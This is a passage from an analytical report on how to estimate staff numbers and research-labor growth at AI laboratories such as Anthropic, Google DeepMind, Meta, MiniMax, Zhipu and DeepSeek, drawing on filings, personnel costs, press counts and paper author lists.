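An error of 26% is small compared with the errors in the profile counts for OpenAI, which were too high by a factor of about two in 2026 and more than four in 2023. But one estimate from one article isn't enough to show that outsiders are generally more accurate about Anthropic.

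One can also test a hypothetical forecast. Suppose that at the end of 2023 an analyst had calculated from The Information's two counts that Anthropic was growing 3.5x a year, and assumed that this rate would continue. Nobody is known to have published this forecast, but extrapolating the latest growth rate is common practice, and Epoch AI does it over shorter periods to fill in recent months.

| Outside figure | Date | Estimate | Disclosed headcount | Error in level | Error in growth, log points per year |
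| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 2023 continued | End of 2024 | 1,059 | 940 | +13% | +0.12 |
| Growth of 2023 continued | September 30, 2026 | 9,620 | 5,300 | +82% | +0.22 |
| *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee* | Mid-June 2026 | 5,000 | 3,950 (interpolated) | +26% | +0.16 |
| "Five times," from IT之家 | September 30, 2026 | 4,700 | 5,300 | −11% | −0.07 |

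The growth errors cover the time since the end of 2023 in the forecast rows and since the end of 2024 in the other two rows.

The forecast was fairly accurate for a year, but growth slowed from 3.5x to 2.7x and the error compounded. After 2.75 years, the predicted workforce was nearly twice the real one. Extrapolating a young company's growth rate for more than a few months is risky, even when the underlying counts are correct.

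Whether outsiders estimated growth more accurately than headcount depends on the length of the period. The error in the annual log growth rate equals the log error in the latest headcount divided by the number of years since the earlier count. The 5,000 figure was 0.23 log points too high. Combined with the 940 from a year and a half earlier, it gives growth of 1.15 log points a year, or 3.2x, a moderate error compared with the true rate of 0.99, or 2.7x. Combined with the 300 from late 2023, it gives a growth rate only 0.09 too high. But combined with the estimate of 2,000 for September 2025, less than nine months before, it gives 1.30, or 3.7x a year, which is quite wrong.

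Outsiders could therefore have estimated Anthropic's growth rate reasonably well from mediocre staff counts spanning two years or more, but not from counts spanning a few months.

This also affects Epoch AI's extrapolation from the previous six months. If two counts are d years apart and the analyst projects h years beyond the later one, an error of x log points in the later count becomes

x · (1 + h/d)

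A projection uses the later count twice, as the starting level and in calculating the growth rate. An analyst who had known Anthropic's true headcount in mid-December 2025, about 2,400, and had accepted the figure of 5,000 for June would have projected about 7,700 employees for September 30. The error would have grown from 26% to 45% in three and a half months.

### Personnel costs as a check

Anthropic's personnel spending offers another way to test its headcount, since the two should rise and fall together. EconoTimes reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier.

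The right divisor is the average headcount over the six months, because someone who joined in June was paid for only part of the period. On the steady curve, headcount rose from about 2,530 to 4,120 during the half-year and averaged about 3,260, which gives $970,000 per employee for six months. That is a very large amount, but most of it is stock awards, and a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May can afford them.

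Kabir's widely quoted figure for the average monthly cost of an employee in the third quarter, $106,920, contains the same mistake about averages. It is $1.7 billion divided by three months and by 5,300 people, the headcount on the quarter's last day. Using the quarter's average headcount, about 4,690, gives roughly $121,000 a month.

Total personnel expenses are a poor check on Anthropic's headcount because they grew 5.9x between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the workforce grew about 2.7x. Expenses in the first half of 2025 work out at $538 million, or about $440,000 for each of some 1,210 employees. An analyst who applied the same cost per employee to the $3.152 billion spent in the first half of 2026 would have estimated an average of 7,100 employees for that period. Anthropic had only 5,300 three months after it ended.

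A few months later, the error was in the opposite direction. Personnel costs rose 8%, from an average of $1.58 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 to $1.7 billion in the third quarter, while average headcount on the steady curve rose 44%.

Stock awards cause most of this. Companies generally value an award on the day they grant it and spread the expense over the years an employee must stay to receive all of it. Suppose a laboratory grants one engineer 10,000 shares worth $20 each and, a year later, grants a colleague in the same job 10,000 shares worth $80 each, with both awards spread over four years. The first award adds $50,000 a year to the company's expenses and the second adds $200,000. When the share price rises this quickly, the expense follows the price more closely than the number of employees.

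A single event can also raise the expense for one quarter without any hiring. Some private companies grant shares that employees receive only after the company goes public, and then record several years of cost at once. If a company buys shares back from its staff for more than their estimated value, the excess also counts as pay. An event like these may explain why costs per employee were higher in the first half of 2026 than in the third quarter.

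EconoTimes reports that Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the increase in the first half to stock awards and $510 million to cash pay, and linked both to the growth of its workforce. Headcount alone can't explain the stock portion, because total personnel costs a year earlier were $538 million, and 2.7 times that is less than $1.5 billion.

Cash pay is a better check. Average headcount rose by about 2,050 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so $510 million works out to $250,000 per additional employee for six months, or $500,000 a year. For comparison, IT之家 reports third-quarter personnel costs of just over $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion in stock awards. The remaining $0.6 billion, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $510,000 a year for each of 4,690 employees.

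The two results agree well, so the cash costs are compatible with a workforce that grew along the steady curve. The match is partly luck, because benefits and payroll taxes may fall outside what Anthropic calls cash compensation, and average pay has probably risen as the staff has become more senior. 腾讯科技 reports that junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of the technical staff after the start of 2025.

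Cash costs also cannot confirm the level of the headcount series, so the evidence for it is the disclosed count itself. If every headcount were 20% too low, the cost per employee would be about $400,000 in both periods, which nobody outside the company could call implausible. Even a twofold error would be hard to detect. With 10,600 employees instead of 5,300, cash costs would be around $255,000 per employee, an unremarkable amount for a technology company in San Francisco.

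### No count of researchers

Press accounts of the filing give a single headcount for the whole company. They don't break it down into research, engineering, sales and administration, and securities rules don't require a breakdown.

The expenses reported for Anthropic don't help much either, because they are grouped by what the money bought. In the first half of 2026, they included $3.152 billion for personnel and $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure. The personnel figure combines researchers' salaries with salespeople's commissions. Many software companies instead report research and development separately from sales and marketing and from administration, which lets an outsider put a rough ceiling on the number of people working in research and development.

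Anthropic's employment study, as reported by 凤凰网, put technical teams at 56% of all employees. With 5,300 employees, that is just under 3,000 technical staff. This is a looser upper limit on research staff, since only some technical staff are research staff.

The two cost lines do have some bearing on the weight of computing power in research effort, another unknown in the estimates of research returns. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about two thirds. At Anthropic, compute was 74% of combined spending on personnel and compute in the first half of 2026. With that weight and Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, the estimated return to research falls from 0.96 to 0.93.

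The change is small, and the new weight isn't obviously better than the old one. Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of running its models for paying customers, which raises computing's share, while its personnel bill includes sales staff, which lowers it. The high value of Anthropic's shares also inflates the personnel bill. A proper weight would use research spending alone, which requires the same missing split between research and everything else.

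## Google DeepMind and Meta: research groups inside larger companies

Unlike Anthropic, Google and Meta mostly employ people who sell advertising, run data centers or build products that have little to do with frontier models. Alphabet, Google's parent, had nearly 199,000 employees in mid-2026, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Meta had 76,000 in October 2025, according to Fortune's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025). The AI divisions make up only a few percent of these totals, so a laboratory could double in size with little change in the companywide headcount.

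An analyst has to decide where the laboratory begins and ends inside the company. Google and Meta have both moved that boundary repeatedly since 2023, and each move changes the count even if nobody joins or leaves the company.

### DeepMind's British accounts

DeepMind looks like the easier case because it is also its own legal entity. Google bought it in 2014, but DeepMind Technologies Limited still files yearly accounts with Companies House, the British company register. British companies normally have to give their average number of employees for the year. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British company gave an average of 110 staff, with staff costs of £258 million.

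DeepMind discloses its staff costs but not its headcount. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 explains that this is because other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce and charge DeepMind for it. These recharges made up all £1,011.9 million of that year's staff costs. FutureSearch notes that the accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no average number of employees. The 2017 accounts also omitted it, which Business Insider called relatively unusual.

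The cost series starts in 2016. The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018), those for 2018 and 2019 from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, and those from 2021 onward from the accounts. The 2020 figure is less certain. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, an article about the 2020 accounts, gives staff costs of £473 million but assigns them to 2019. The Standard gives £468 million for 2019, so ITPro's figure is probably for 2020.

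| Year | Staff costs (£ million) | Change on the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 105 | |
| 2017 | 200 | +90% |
| 2018 | 398 | +99% |
| 2019 | 468 | +18% |
| 2020 | 473 (probably) | +1% |
| 2021 | 969 | +105% |
| 2022 | 595 | −39% |
| 2023 | 826 | +39% |
| 2024 | 1,012 | +22% |

Headcount can't have followed this path. The Standard put DeepMind at around 1,000 employees when the 2019 accounts came out, which implies a cost of about £468,000 per employee. At that rate the company would have had 2,070 employees in 2021 and 1,270 in 2022, so 800 people would have had to leave in a single year, which did not happen. Stock awards are a more likely cause, because Alphabet's share price fell by about two fifths during 2022. If the group charges DeepMind for awards at their current value, the charge falls with the share price. The accounts don't break the costs down, so this is a guess.

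The growth rate calculated from the costs depends almost entirely on the base year. Costs rose 1.4% a year from 2021 to 2024, but 30% a year from 2022 to 2024.

The costs also depend on how Alphabet bills its own subsidiaries. DeepMind pays the group for its staff and sells its research back at a margin. In 2024 its administration expenses fell by £277 million, which DeepMind attributes to lower recharges, while staff costs rose by £186 million. Its other administration expenses must therefore have fallen from £564 million to £102 million. Because the laboratory was still adding staff, this looks more like a change in billing than a change in research. When Ernst & Young audited DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) for the previous year, it considered the risk that managers could distort the figures through recharged payroll, and tested the calculations. It gave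 the accounts a clean opinion, but accurate accounts can still be a poor guide to headcount.

The accounts also leave out much of the laboratory. The company has no branches outside Britain, and FutureSearch puts DeepMind's British staff at roughly 1,000 to 2,000. Dividing the 2024 costs by that range gives between £0.5 million and £1 million per person, compared with £2.3 million at OpenAI's British company. An analyst might look for the missing employees in Google's main British company. Its headcount fell from 7,422 to 7,029 in 2024, according to City AM's *Google DeepMind*, a page that collects the newspaper's stories on the laboratory. But that company also employs many people who have nothing to do with DeepMind, and its staff shrank by 5% in a year when DeepMind's staff costs rose by 22%. (The DeepMind accounts do report carbon emissions from commuting, which ought to track headcount,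 but they combine them with emissions from business travel.)

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimate DeepMind's wages by dividing its staff costs by PitchBook's headcounts, and count these wages among their most reliable. If PitchBook counts staff worldwide, the costs and the headcounts cover different groups. Whitfill and Wu use the wages to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily laboratories substitute chips for people, by comparing chips per employee with wages relative to chip prices. If a headcount is 20% too high, both chips per employee and the wage are too low by the same proportion. The two then seem to move together one for one, which pulls the estimated elasticity toward 1. Their two models give 2.58 and −0.10, on opposite sides of 1, so the estimates would probably differ even more without such errors.

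### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, was much larger than DeepMind had been, without any new hiring. This increase appears in worldwide headcounts but not in the British accounts, since DeepMind states that the merger had no impact on the company's operations.

The best-documented count comes from The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025), an organization chart. The version updated on March 18, 2025, shows Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, overseeing around 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Read literally, "two years earlier" is March 2023, a month before the merger. But the version updated on September 8, 2025, has the same numbers and wording, and two years before that is September 2023, after the merger. Whether the 2,500 includes Brain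 therefore seems to depend on which version the analyst uses.

The 2,500 figure more likely describes the merged unit. ITPro reported that DeepMind had just over 1,000 employees when the 2020 accounts came out. MokaHR's *Talent culture strategy at Google DeepMind*, an article by a recruiting software vendor, gives 1,567 for 2022. It names no source, but the number falls between the other two. DeepMind alone would have needed to grow by 60% within months to reach 2,500 by March 2023.

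On that reading, the growth from 2022 to March 2025 has two parts:

ln(5,600/1,567) = ln(2,500/1,567) + ln(5,600/2,500)

or 1.274 = 0.467 + 0.807. The first part is mostly the merger, so more than a third of the apparent growth came from Google combining two groups it already had.

Even the second part includes more than hiring, because after the merger Google moved several other teams into the unit, including the one behind its Gemini chatbot. An estimate from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks AI staff through public information, may come closer to hiring alone. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki found DeepMind's research and engineering headcount had grown by 27% a year.

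| What the growth includes | Calculation | Log points per year | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, the merger and later transfers | 1,567 at the end of 2022 to 5,600 in March 2025 | 0.58 | 1.8x |
| Hiring and later transfers | 2,500 in April 2023 to 5,600 in March 2025 | 0.42 | 1.5x |
| Mostly hiring, research and engineering roles only | Zeki's estimate | 0.24 | 1.3x |

If the whole unit hired at the rate Zeki reports for researchers, its 5,600 people in March 2025 correspond to about 3,550 at the time of the merger. The unit had 2,500 then, so teams with about 1,050 people must have moved in later from elsewhere in Google. This estimate is rough because DeepMind may have added other staff faster than researchers, and it is unclear how Zeki counts people who worked at Brain before 2023.

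The merger may also have affected Zeki's other figures. Nolan reports that DeepMind had about 12 arrivals for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. The merger took place in the earlier quarter. If Brain's researchers changed the employer on their profiles from Google to Google DeepMind that spring, Zeki may have counted some of them as arrivals, and the decline since then would look steeper than it was.

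Leaving out the whole jump from the merger seems the better default. Brain's researchers had worked on large language models for years and had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, so much of their work already counted toward frontier progress. Part of the jump could still be counted as real growth. According to MokaHR, Google moved hundreds of engineers from both groups onto the project that became Gemini. If some of them had been working on unrelated problems, the effort going into Google's frontier models rose even though its research staff did not.

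The choice affects the estimated return to research. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for efficiency and computing power, and two thirds of the weight on computing power, the return is 1.04 if labor grew by 0.58 log points and 1.16 if it grew by 0.24. This difference is larger than the one caused by wrongly counting salespeople as researchers, though data from other laboratories would dilute it in a field-wide estimate.

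### DeepMind's size now

By December 2026 the figure of 5,600 was more than 20 months old. Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind* gives about 6,000 for 2025. MokaHR gives around 8,000 for early 2026, again without a source. Extending the 5,600 at its earlier growth rate of 1.5x a year gives almost the same number, so MokaHR's figure may be an extrapolation. At Zeki's growth rate of 27% a year, the 5,600 would reach about 8,400 by early December 2026. Unless Google has moved more teams into the unit, even that may be too high, because a falling ratio of arrivals to departures usually means slower growth.

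The Wikipedia article also makes it easy to confuse the legal company with the worldwide unit. Its summary box lists the British company's revenue of £1.33 billion alongside the worldwide unit's 6,000 employees. Dividing one by the other gives £222,000, which is not the revenue per employee of either the company or the unit.

Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates from profile data that DeepMind had 4,013 employees in March 2026, 28% below the press count from a year earlier. For OpenAI, Revelio's count was almost twice the press figure. The DeepMind count is probably low because many people in the unit, especially those who came from Brain or the chatbot team, still list its more famous parent, Google, as their employer. False claims of employment have the opposite effect on profile counts. Revelio also assigns all 4,013 people to DeepMind Technologies Ltd.,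 which reports in its accounts that other companies employ its workforce.

The next press count may cover yet another set of people. The Information counted the people Hassabis oversaw, but in August 2026 he gave up daily control to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the technology chief, now runs operations. A count of everyone under him could differ from The Information's if any team changed managers during the transition.

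### Meta's changing units

Meta has no separate company for its AI research, so an analyst has to follow a succession of internal units. The oldest is FAIR, which began in 2013 as Facebook AI Research and concentrated on long-term, published work. In early 2023 Meta created a separate generative AI group to bring the technology into its products. In June 2025, after its Llama 4 model was poorly received and several senior staff left, it formed Meta Superintelligence Labs. Parameter's *Meta lays off 600 employees from Superintelligence Labs AI unit* describes the hiring campaign that followed, led personally by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labeling company Scale AI, became chief AI officer.

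By October 2025 Meta had four AI teams. SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) lists the older research unit, a product unit, an infrastructure unit and the new TBD Lab. TBD Lab developed the next generation of Meta's models and, according to Parameter, had several dozen researchers and engineers.

On October 22, 2025, Meta announced it was cutting about 600 jobs. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that the cuts spared TBD Lab, where many of the highly paid recent hires worked, and fell on the other three teams.

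Sources disagree on whether the division had about 3,000 people before or after Meta cut 600 jobs. TBPN Digest's *Meta cuts 600 jobs at AI Superintelligence Labs* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, gives 3,000 as the number before the cuts, while other press reports give just under 3,000 as the number remaining. One of these sources may have misreported whether the figure was from before or after the cuts, so the division had either about 2,400 or about 3,000 people afterward.

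| Unit | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Meta | 76,000 | 75,400 | −0.8% |
| Superintelligence Labs, if it had 3,000 before | 3,000 | 2,400 | −20% |
| Superintelligence Labs, if it had 3,000 after | 3,600 | 3,000 | −17% |
| TBD Lab | Several dozen | Several dozen | None |

The top row assumes that all 600 people left the company, which is unlikely. According to Particle News' *Meta cuts 600 jobs in Superintelligence Lab to speed decisions*, Meta said it was helping most of them find other jobs inside the company. A researcher who moved to the advertising group and kept training models there would disappear from the division's count but would still do similar work for Meta. The fall in the count would then overstate Meta's loss of staff, just as the rise in the count after the Brain merger overstated the gain.

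The trend depends just as much on which unit is counted. TBD Lab did not exist at the start of 2025, so its logarithmic growth rate for that year is undefined. The three older teams shrank by about a fifth in October. A researcher who moved from FAIR to TBD Lab lowered one count and raised the other without changing Meta's research effort. Zeki, which counts by role instead of by unit, found three arrivals for every departure among Meta's researchers and advanced engineers in 2025, so by that measure Meta's research staff grew that year despite the cuts.

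Weighting people by pay also changes the estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues weight research inputs by spending. According to TBPN Digest, some of the protected researchers earn hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose, much more conservatively, that TBD Lab had 50 people costing $20 million a year each and the other 2,950 people in the division cost $500,000 each. Cutting 600 of the lower-paid group would remove 20% of the staff but only 12% of the payroll. Pay may not reflect research output this closely, though, since Meta was paying partly to lure people away from competitors.

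Meta was still recruiting from other laboratories in 2026. Nolan reports that it hired 21% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August. A count from October 2025 would therefore be a weak guide to the division's present size, even if we knew whether it gave the size before or after the cuts.

### Why a division is not comparable with OpenAI

OpenAI has to employ its own lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, while DeepMind can use Google's. Suppose a large corporation buys the invented laboratory described earlier, which has 1,000 employees, 250 of them research scientists and research engineers. The corporation's own departments absorb 300 of the 400 people in sales, finance, law and similar jobs. Its data center organization takes the 150 infrastructure engineers, and its product group takes the 200 product engineers. The AI division now has 350 people,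 and the research share has risen from 25% to 71%, although the same 250 people do the same research.

A year later the corporation moves the product engineers back into the division, much as Google did with the Gemini chatbot team. The division grows by 57% to 550 people, and the research share falls to 45%. An analyst who knew only the two headcounts would calculate that research labor grew by 0.45 log points, although it did not grow.

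Comparing headcounts may therefore understate how many researchers a division has relative to an independent company. The steady curve between OpenAI's press counts gives about 2,100 employees for March 2025, when DeepMind had 5,600, 2.7 times as many. If researchers made up 25% of OpenAI's staff and 45% of DeepMind's, DeepMind would have had almost five times as many researchers. These shares are invented to illustrate the direction of the error, and the real ones are unknown.

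The division also leaves out people who improve models. The 150 infrastructure engineers in the example still make training runs cheaper after they join the data center organization. The engineers who design Google's AI chips work largely outside DeepMind, though their work on better chips helps make training cheaper.

Counting everyone in the division creates an error in the other direction, because some of its researchers work on something else. DeepMind has staff in protein science, genomics, nuclear fusion and robotics, and few of them are trying to make general-purpose language models more efficient. Nolan reports that Zeki found a "net loss" in language and multimodal models, because 19.2% of the people who left in the past year specialized in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But with two arrivals for every departure, 100 departures would include about 19 such specialists,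 and the matching 200 arrivals would include about 31. DeepMind would then have gained specialists, even though they made up a smaller share of arrivals than of departures.

### The case for and against counting the main division

Epoch AI counts the staff of a company's main AI division if that division "largely captures" the company's AI efforts, so its figures for Google cover only Google DeepMind. Such a count excludes support staff, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may also miss people who work on AI outside the division.

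The best argument for the rule is that the alternatives are worse. Alphabet's total of 199,000 employees contains almost no information about its AI research, and counting everyone at Google who improves models would require internal records that outsiders lack. Journalists do report the size of divisions, because a division has a name and a leader. If the division's boundary doesn't change, the omission of support staff and outside engineers also matters less for estimates of growth, just as a data vendor's consistent undercount cancels out.

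The boundaries of these research groups have changed too often for counts of each company's main AI division to be comparable over time. Before 2023, Google had two large AI research groups, and neither accounted for most of its AI work, so it is unclear which one to count for those years. If an analyst extends Epoch AI's Google series backward with counts of DeepMind alone, the merger of the two groups will look like growth. Meta's main division had a different name and different members before June 2025.

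Analysts can measure growth better by first fixing which teams they count. For Google, this means adding Brain's staff to DeepMind's in the years before the merger, if a count is available. Otherwise, they can calculate growth in log points for each period between reorganizations and add up the results, leaving out changes on the dates when teams moved. For Google DeepMind, this gives at most 0.42 log points a year between April 2023 and March 2025, and less after excluding the chatbot team and others that were transferred in. Meta Superintelligence Labs' growth rate can't be calculated because press reports give only one count, around 3,000, which could date from before or after the October 2025 cuts.

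## Chinese laboratories: prospectuses, author lists and press reports

Profile data is the easiest source to collect for an American laboratory, but it is nearly useless for a Chinese one. LinkedIn closed its last app for mainland China in 2023, and few employees of Chinese laboratories keep a profile there. When coverage is low, a vendor's headcount estimate depends almost entirely on the share of employees it assumes have profiles. Suppose a vendor finds 200 genuine profiles. If it assumes that 20% of employees have one, it estimates a headcount of 1,000. Assuming 15% gives 1,333, and assuming 25% gives 800. At a company where 90% of employees have profiles, a five-point error changes the estimate by only about 6%. The few employees of Chinese laboratories who have profiles are probably unusual as well, since those who studied abroad or deal with foreign customers have more reason to be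 on LinkedIn.

Most of the leading groups are also private or belong to much larger companies. Qwen is a team at the e-commerce company Alibaba, and Seed is a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba's total headcount is as poor a guide to the size of Qwen as Alphabet's is to the size of Google DeepMind. Epoch AI still omits Alibaba from its database for lack of data.

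Two other sources partly make up for this. Two Chinese developers have listed their shares in Hong Kong and now disclose staff numbers, and DeepSeek names its contributors at the end of its technical reports.

### MiniMax and Zhipu

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026, respectively. Companies listing there first publish a prospectus, which serves the same purpose as an American S-1. Afterward, the exchange's rules require them to report the number and pay of their employees at least once a year, so outsiders get a series of dated, companywide counts.

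MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops language, video and speech models and runs several consumer apps. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), an account of its prospectus, reports that the company had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development, which works out to about 284 people.

A share of 74% is far above the 25% at the invented laboratory of 1,000 people, but "research and development" is a much wider category than research staff. MiniMax's main development subsidiaries work on both foundation models and products. Only about 100 employees fall outside research and development, and few of them are likely to be product engineers, because they have to cover sales, finance, law, recruiting and the daily operation of apps such as Talkie and Hailuo AI. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the company had served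 more than 236 million users by the end of that year. Most of the engineers who built those apps are presumably among the 284.

The figure is therefore closer to technical staff. At the invented laboratory, 250 of the 600 technical staff are research scientists or research engineers. If MiniMax had the same mix, its research staff would number about 118, or 31% of headcount. The true number could be well above that, because a small company with five kinds of model to maintain may need more researchers per product engineer. MiniMax had some incentive to use a wide definition, since it listed under a chapter of the Hong Kong rules for specialist technology companies, whose investors expect a lot of research.

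The next firm count comes from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, which gives 568 full-time employees on the last day of that period. If the prospectus figure is from September 30, the two counts are nine months apart and growth is

g = ln(568/385) / 0.75 = 0.52 log points per year

or 1.7x a year. The data site Alpha Spread has an undated figure of 428 full-time employees in *MiniMax Group Inc*. Steady growth between the two disclosed counts would have reached 428 in mid-December 2025, so this is probably the count for the end of the year.

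Research and development (R&D) staff may have grown more slowly than the total, because MiniMax attributes part of the rise in its administrative expenses to a larger headcount in its management departments. If the R&D share had stayed at 74%, the company would have had about 420 R&D staff in June 2026. If the share had fallen to 70%, it would have had about 398, and their number would have grown by 0.45 log points a year, or 1.6x.

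Employee costs provide a rough check on MiniMax's headcount before September 2025. The company spent $68.9 million on employees in the first half of 2026, up 92% from $35.9 million a year earlier. Excluding share-based payments, the cost rose 39%, from about $29.3 million to $40.7 million. The average headcount in the first half of 2026 was about 500. If the cost per employee excluding shares had not changed, the average a year earlier would have been about 360, slightly below the 385 in September 2025. MiniMax may therefore have hired few people in the middle of 2025 and many more as its listing approached, but changes in average pay could produce the same pattern.

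Zhipu, based in Beijing, is about twice as large. Analysts searching company databases need its registered name, which has been Knowledge Atlas Technology since March 2025. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* lists 1,094 permanent employees on that date. The section on employees does not break this total down by role, so it does not show what share are researchers.

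Applying MiniMax's 74% share of staff in research and development to Zhipu would give 810 such employees, but the two businesses are different. Zhipu earned 74% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, and it reports that it put more resources into delivering these projects. This work needs engineers on site, and the company may or may not count them as research and development staff.

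Zhipu's accounts don't settle the question either. The company spent RMB 1,363 million on pay in 2025, including share awards. Its selling and administrative expenses were RMB 896 million. If all of that was pay, the remaining RMB 467 million, or 34% of the pay bill, went to people in research, development and delivery. If very little of it was pay, their share could be close to 100%, so the range is too wide to be useful.

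The phrases "full-time employees" and "permanent employees" may also exclude different people. An intern on a fixed-term contract who works full time on training data could be counted in one company's total but not the other's.

Both companies report research and development spending separately from the cost of serving customers. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing do not, so the Chinese figures give a better idea of how much research spending goes to staff. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026. Pay for the entire company equalled 23% of that amount, so even if every employee was a researcher, at least 77% of the research budget went to other things. MiniMax says the budget grew mainly because of cloud services for training. By the same calculation, at least 57% of Zhipu's research budget went to things other than staff.

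Raising the weight of computing power in Ho and Whitfill's estimate from two thirds to 77% lowers the return to research from 0.96 to 0.92, close to the 0.93 obtained from Anthropic's costs. But the MiniMax figure has a different flaw, because the company's budget includes the final training of models it sells as well as the experiments that lead to better methods.

### Turning DeepSeek's contributor lists into a staff count

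DeepSeek publishes no headcount, so an analyst can start from the names on its technical reports and use press estimates of its total staff as a check. The most detailed count of the names is in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. It covers 223 authors across five reports, from the January 2024 paper on DeepSeek's first language model to the January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1.

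Even counting the names takes some care. Two people, Shengfeng Ye and Yanhong Xu, appear twice in some lists because they had two roles. The R1 report exists in two versions with different author lists. The PDF has 194 distinct names, and the web listing has five that are missing from the PDF, for a combined total of 199. Zegart and Johnston give 200 in their table and 201 in a note. A difference of one or two is unimportant, but a program that treats spelling variants as different people will overcount researchers.

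The analyst then removes people who have left. DeepSeek credits former staff and, in its larger reports, marks them with an asterisk. Pooling several reports adds more former staff to the count, because a person who left in February 2024 stays in the pool. The 223 names are therefore people who contributed at some point, and the latest single list is a better basis for a headcount.

The reports on DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models group contributors into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. The first paper instead lists 86 authors and separately acknowledges 53 people in annotation, business, compliance and design, 40 of whom were authors on later reports. Adding these 53 to the authors makes the three lists comparable. The table counts all 86 authors as research and engineering staff, which is an assumption, and counts Ye and Xu in the same group because both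 had research and engineering among their roles.

| Report | Date | Research and engineering | Other named staff | Total | Research and engineering share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | 53 | 139 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 107 | 49 | 156 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 150 | 47 | 197 | 76% |

The author count rose from 86 to 156 in four months, an increase of 81%, mostly because DeepSeek decided to list annotators and business staff as authors. On comparable figures, research and engineering staff grew by 24% over those months and the total by 12%.

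During 2024, DeepSeek's research and engineering staff grew by about 0.57 log points, or 1.8x, while its total staff grew by 0.36, or 1.4x. The number of other staff hardly changed. Total headcount would therefore have understated the growth of research labor at DeepSeek, though it overstates that growth at Anthropic, where the technical share has been falling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* has this problem because it uses PitchBook's headcounts for DeepSeek and assumes a constant ratio of research to operations staff.

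"Research and engineering" still includes infrastructure engineers and perhaps some people who work on DeepSeek's app. The other two reports don't help to separate these staff from researchers, since they rank people by contribution instead of role. The R1 report has 18 "core contributors" and 176 others. The June 2024 report on a coding model has only four core contributors and 35 others, compared with 156 people in May, because it covers a single project.

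The last and hardest step is to allow for staff whom no list names. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. A common method uses the number seen once, f1, and the number seen twice, f2:

missed = f1² / (2 · f2)

Zegart and Johnston found 22 people on one report and 55 on two, which gives an estimate of 22²/110, or about four missing people. This is far too low. The formula assumes that the lists are independent samples from a fixed group, but the V3 and R1 reports appeared a month apart and have at least 173 names in common. Someone who joined in late 2024 would probably appear on exactly those two, which raises the number of people on two reports and lowers the estimate. The estimate also leaves out staff who never work on a model, such as accountants, because they will not appear on any list, however many DeepSeek publishes.

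A judgment about coverage is more honest than the formula. Suppose that 5% of the 150 research and engineering contributors to V3 had left by December 2024, and that the list named between 80% and 95% of those still working there. DeepSeek then had between

150 × 0.95 / 0.95 = 150 and 150 × 0.95 / 0.80 = 178

research and engineering staff. Both rates are guesses, though the asterisks would allow an analyst to replace the first one with a count. A reliable press figure for the whole company would help with the second. If journalists reported 400 employees, for example, half the company would be missing from the V3 list, and the analyst would have to explain what those people did. If they reported 160, the list of 197 would have to include former staff, interns or outside collaborators.

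The V3 list also includes about 30 annotators. If OpenAI hires contractors for the same work, annotators count toward DeepSeek's staff but not OpenAI's.

### What the Hoover study found about the authors

Zegart and Johnston were mainly interested in where DeepSeek's researchers came from. They looked up the authors in OpenAlex, an open catalog of academic publications, and found profiles for 211 of the 223. Affiliations were available for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had been at an American institution at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

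The study also disputes the idea that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced staff. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. The 31 people who worked on all five reports, whom the study calls the Key Team, had a median of 501 citations. OpenAI's o1 report had 265 authors, with a median of 338 citations and an h-index of 6. These medians are too close to show that either group was more experienced.

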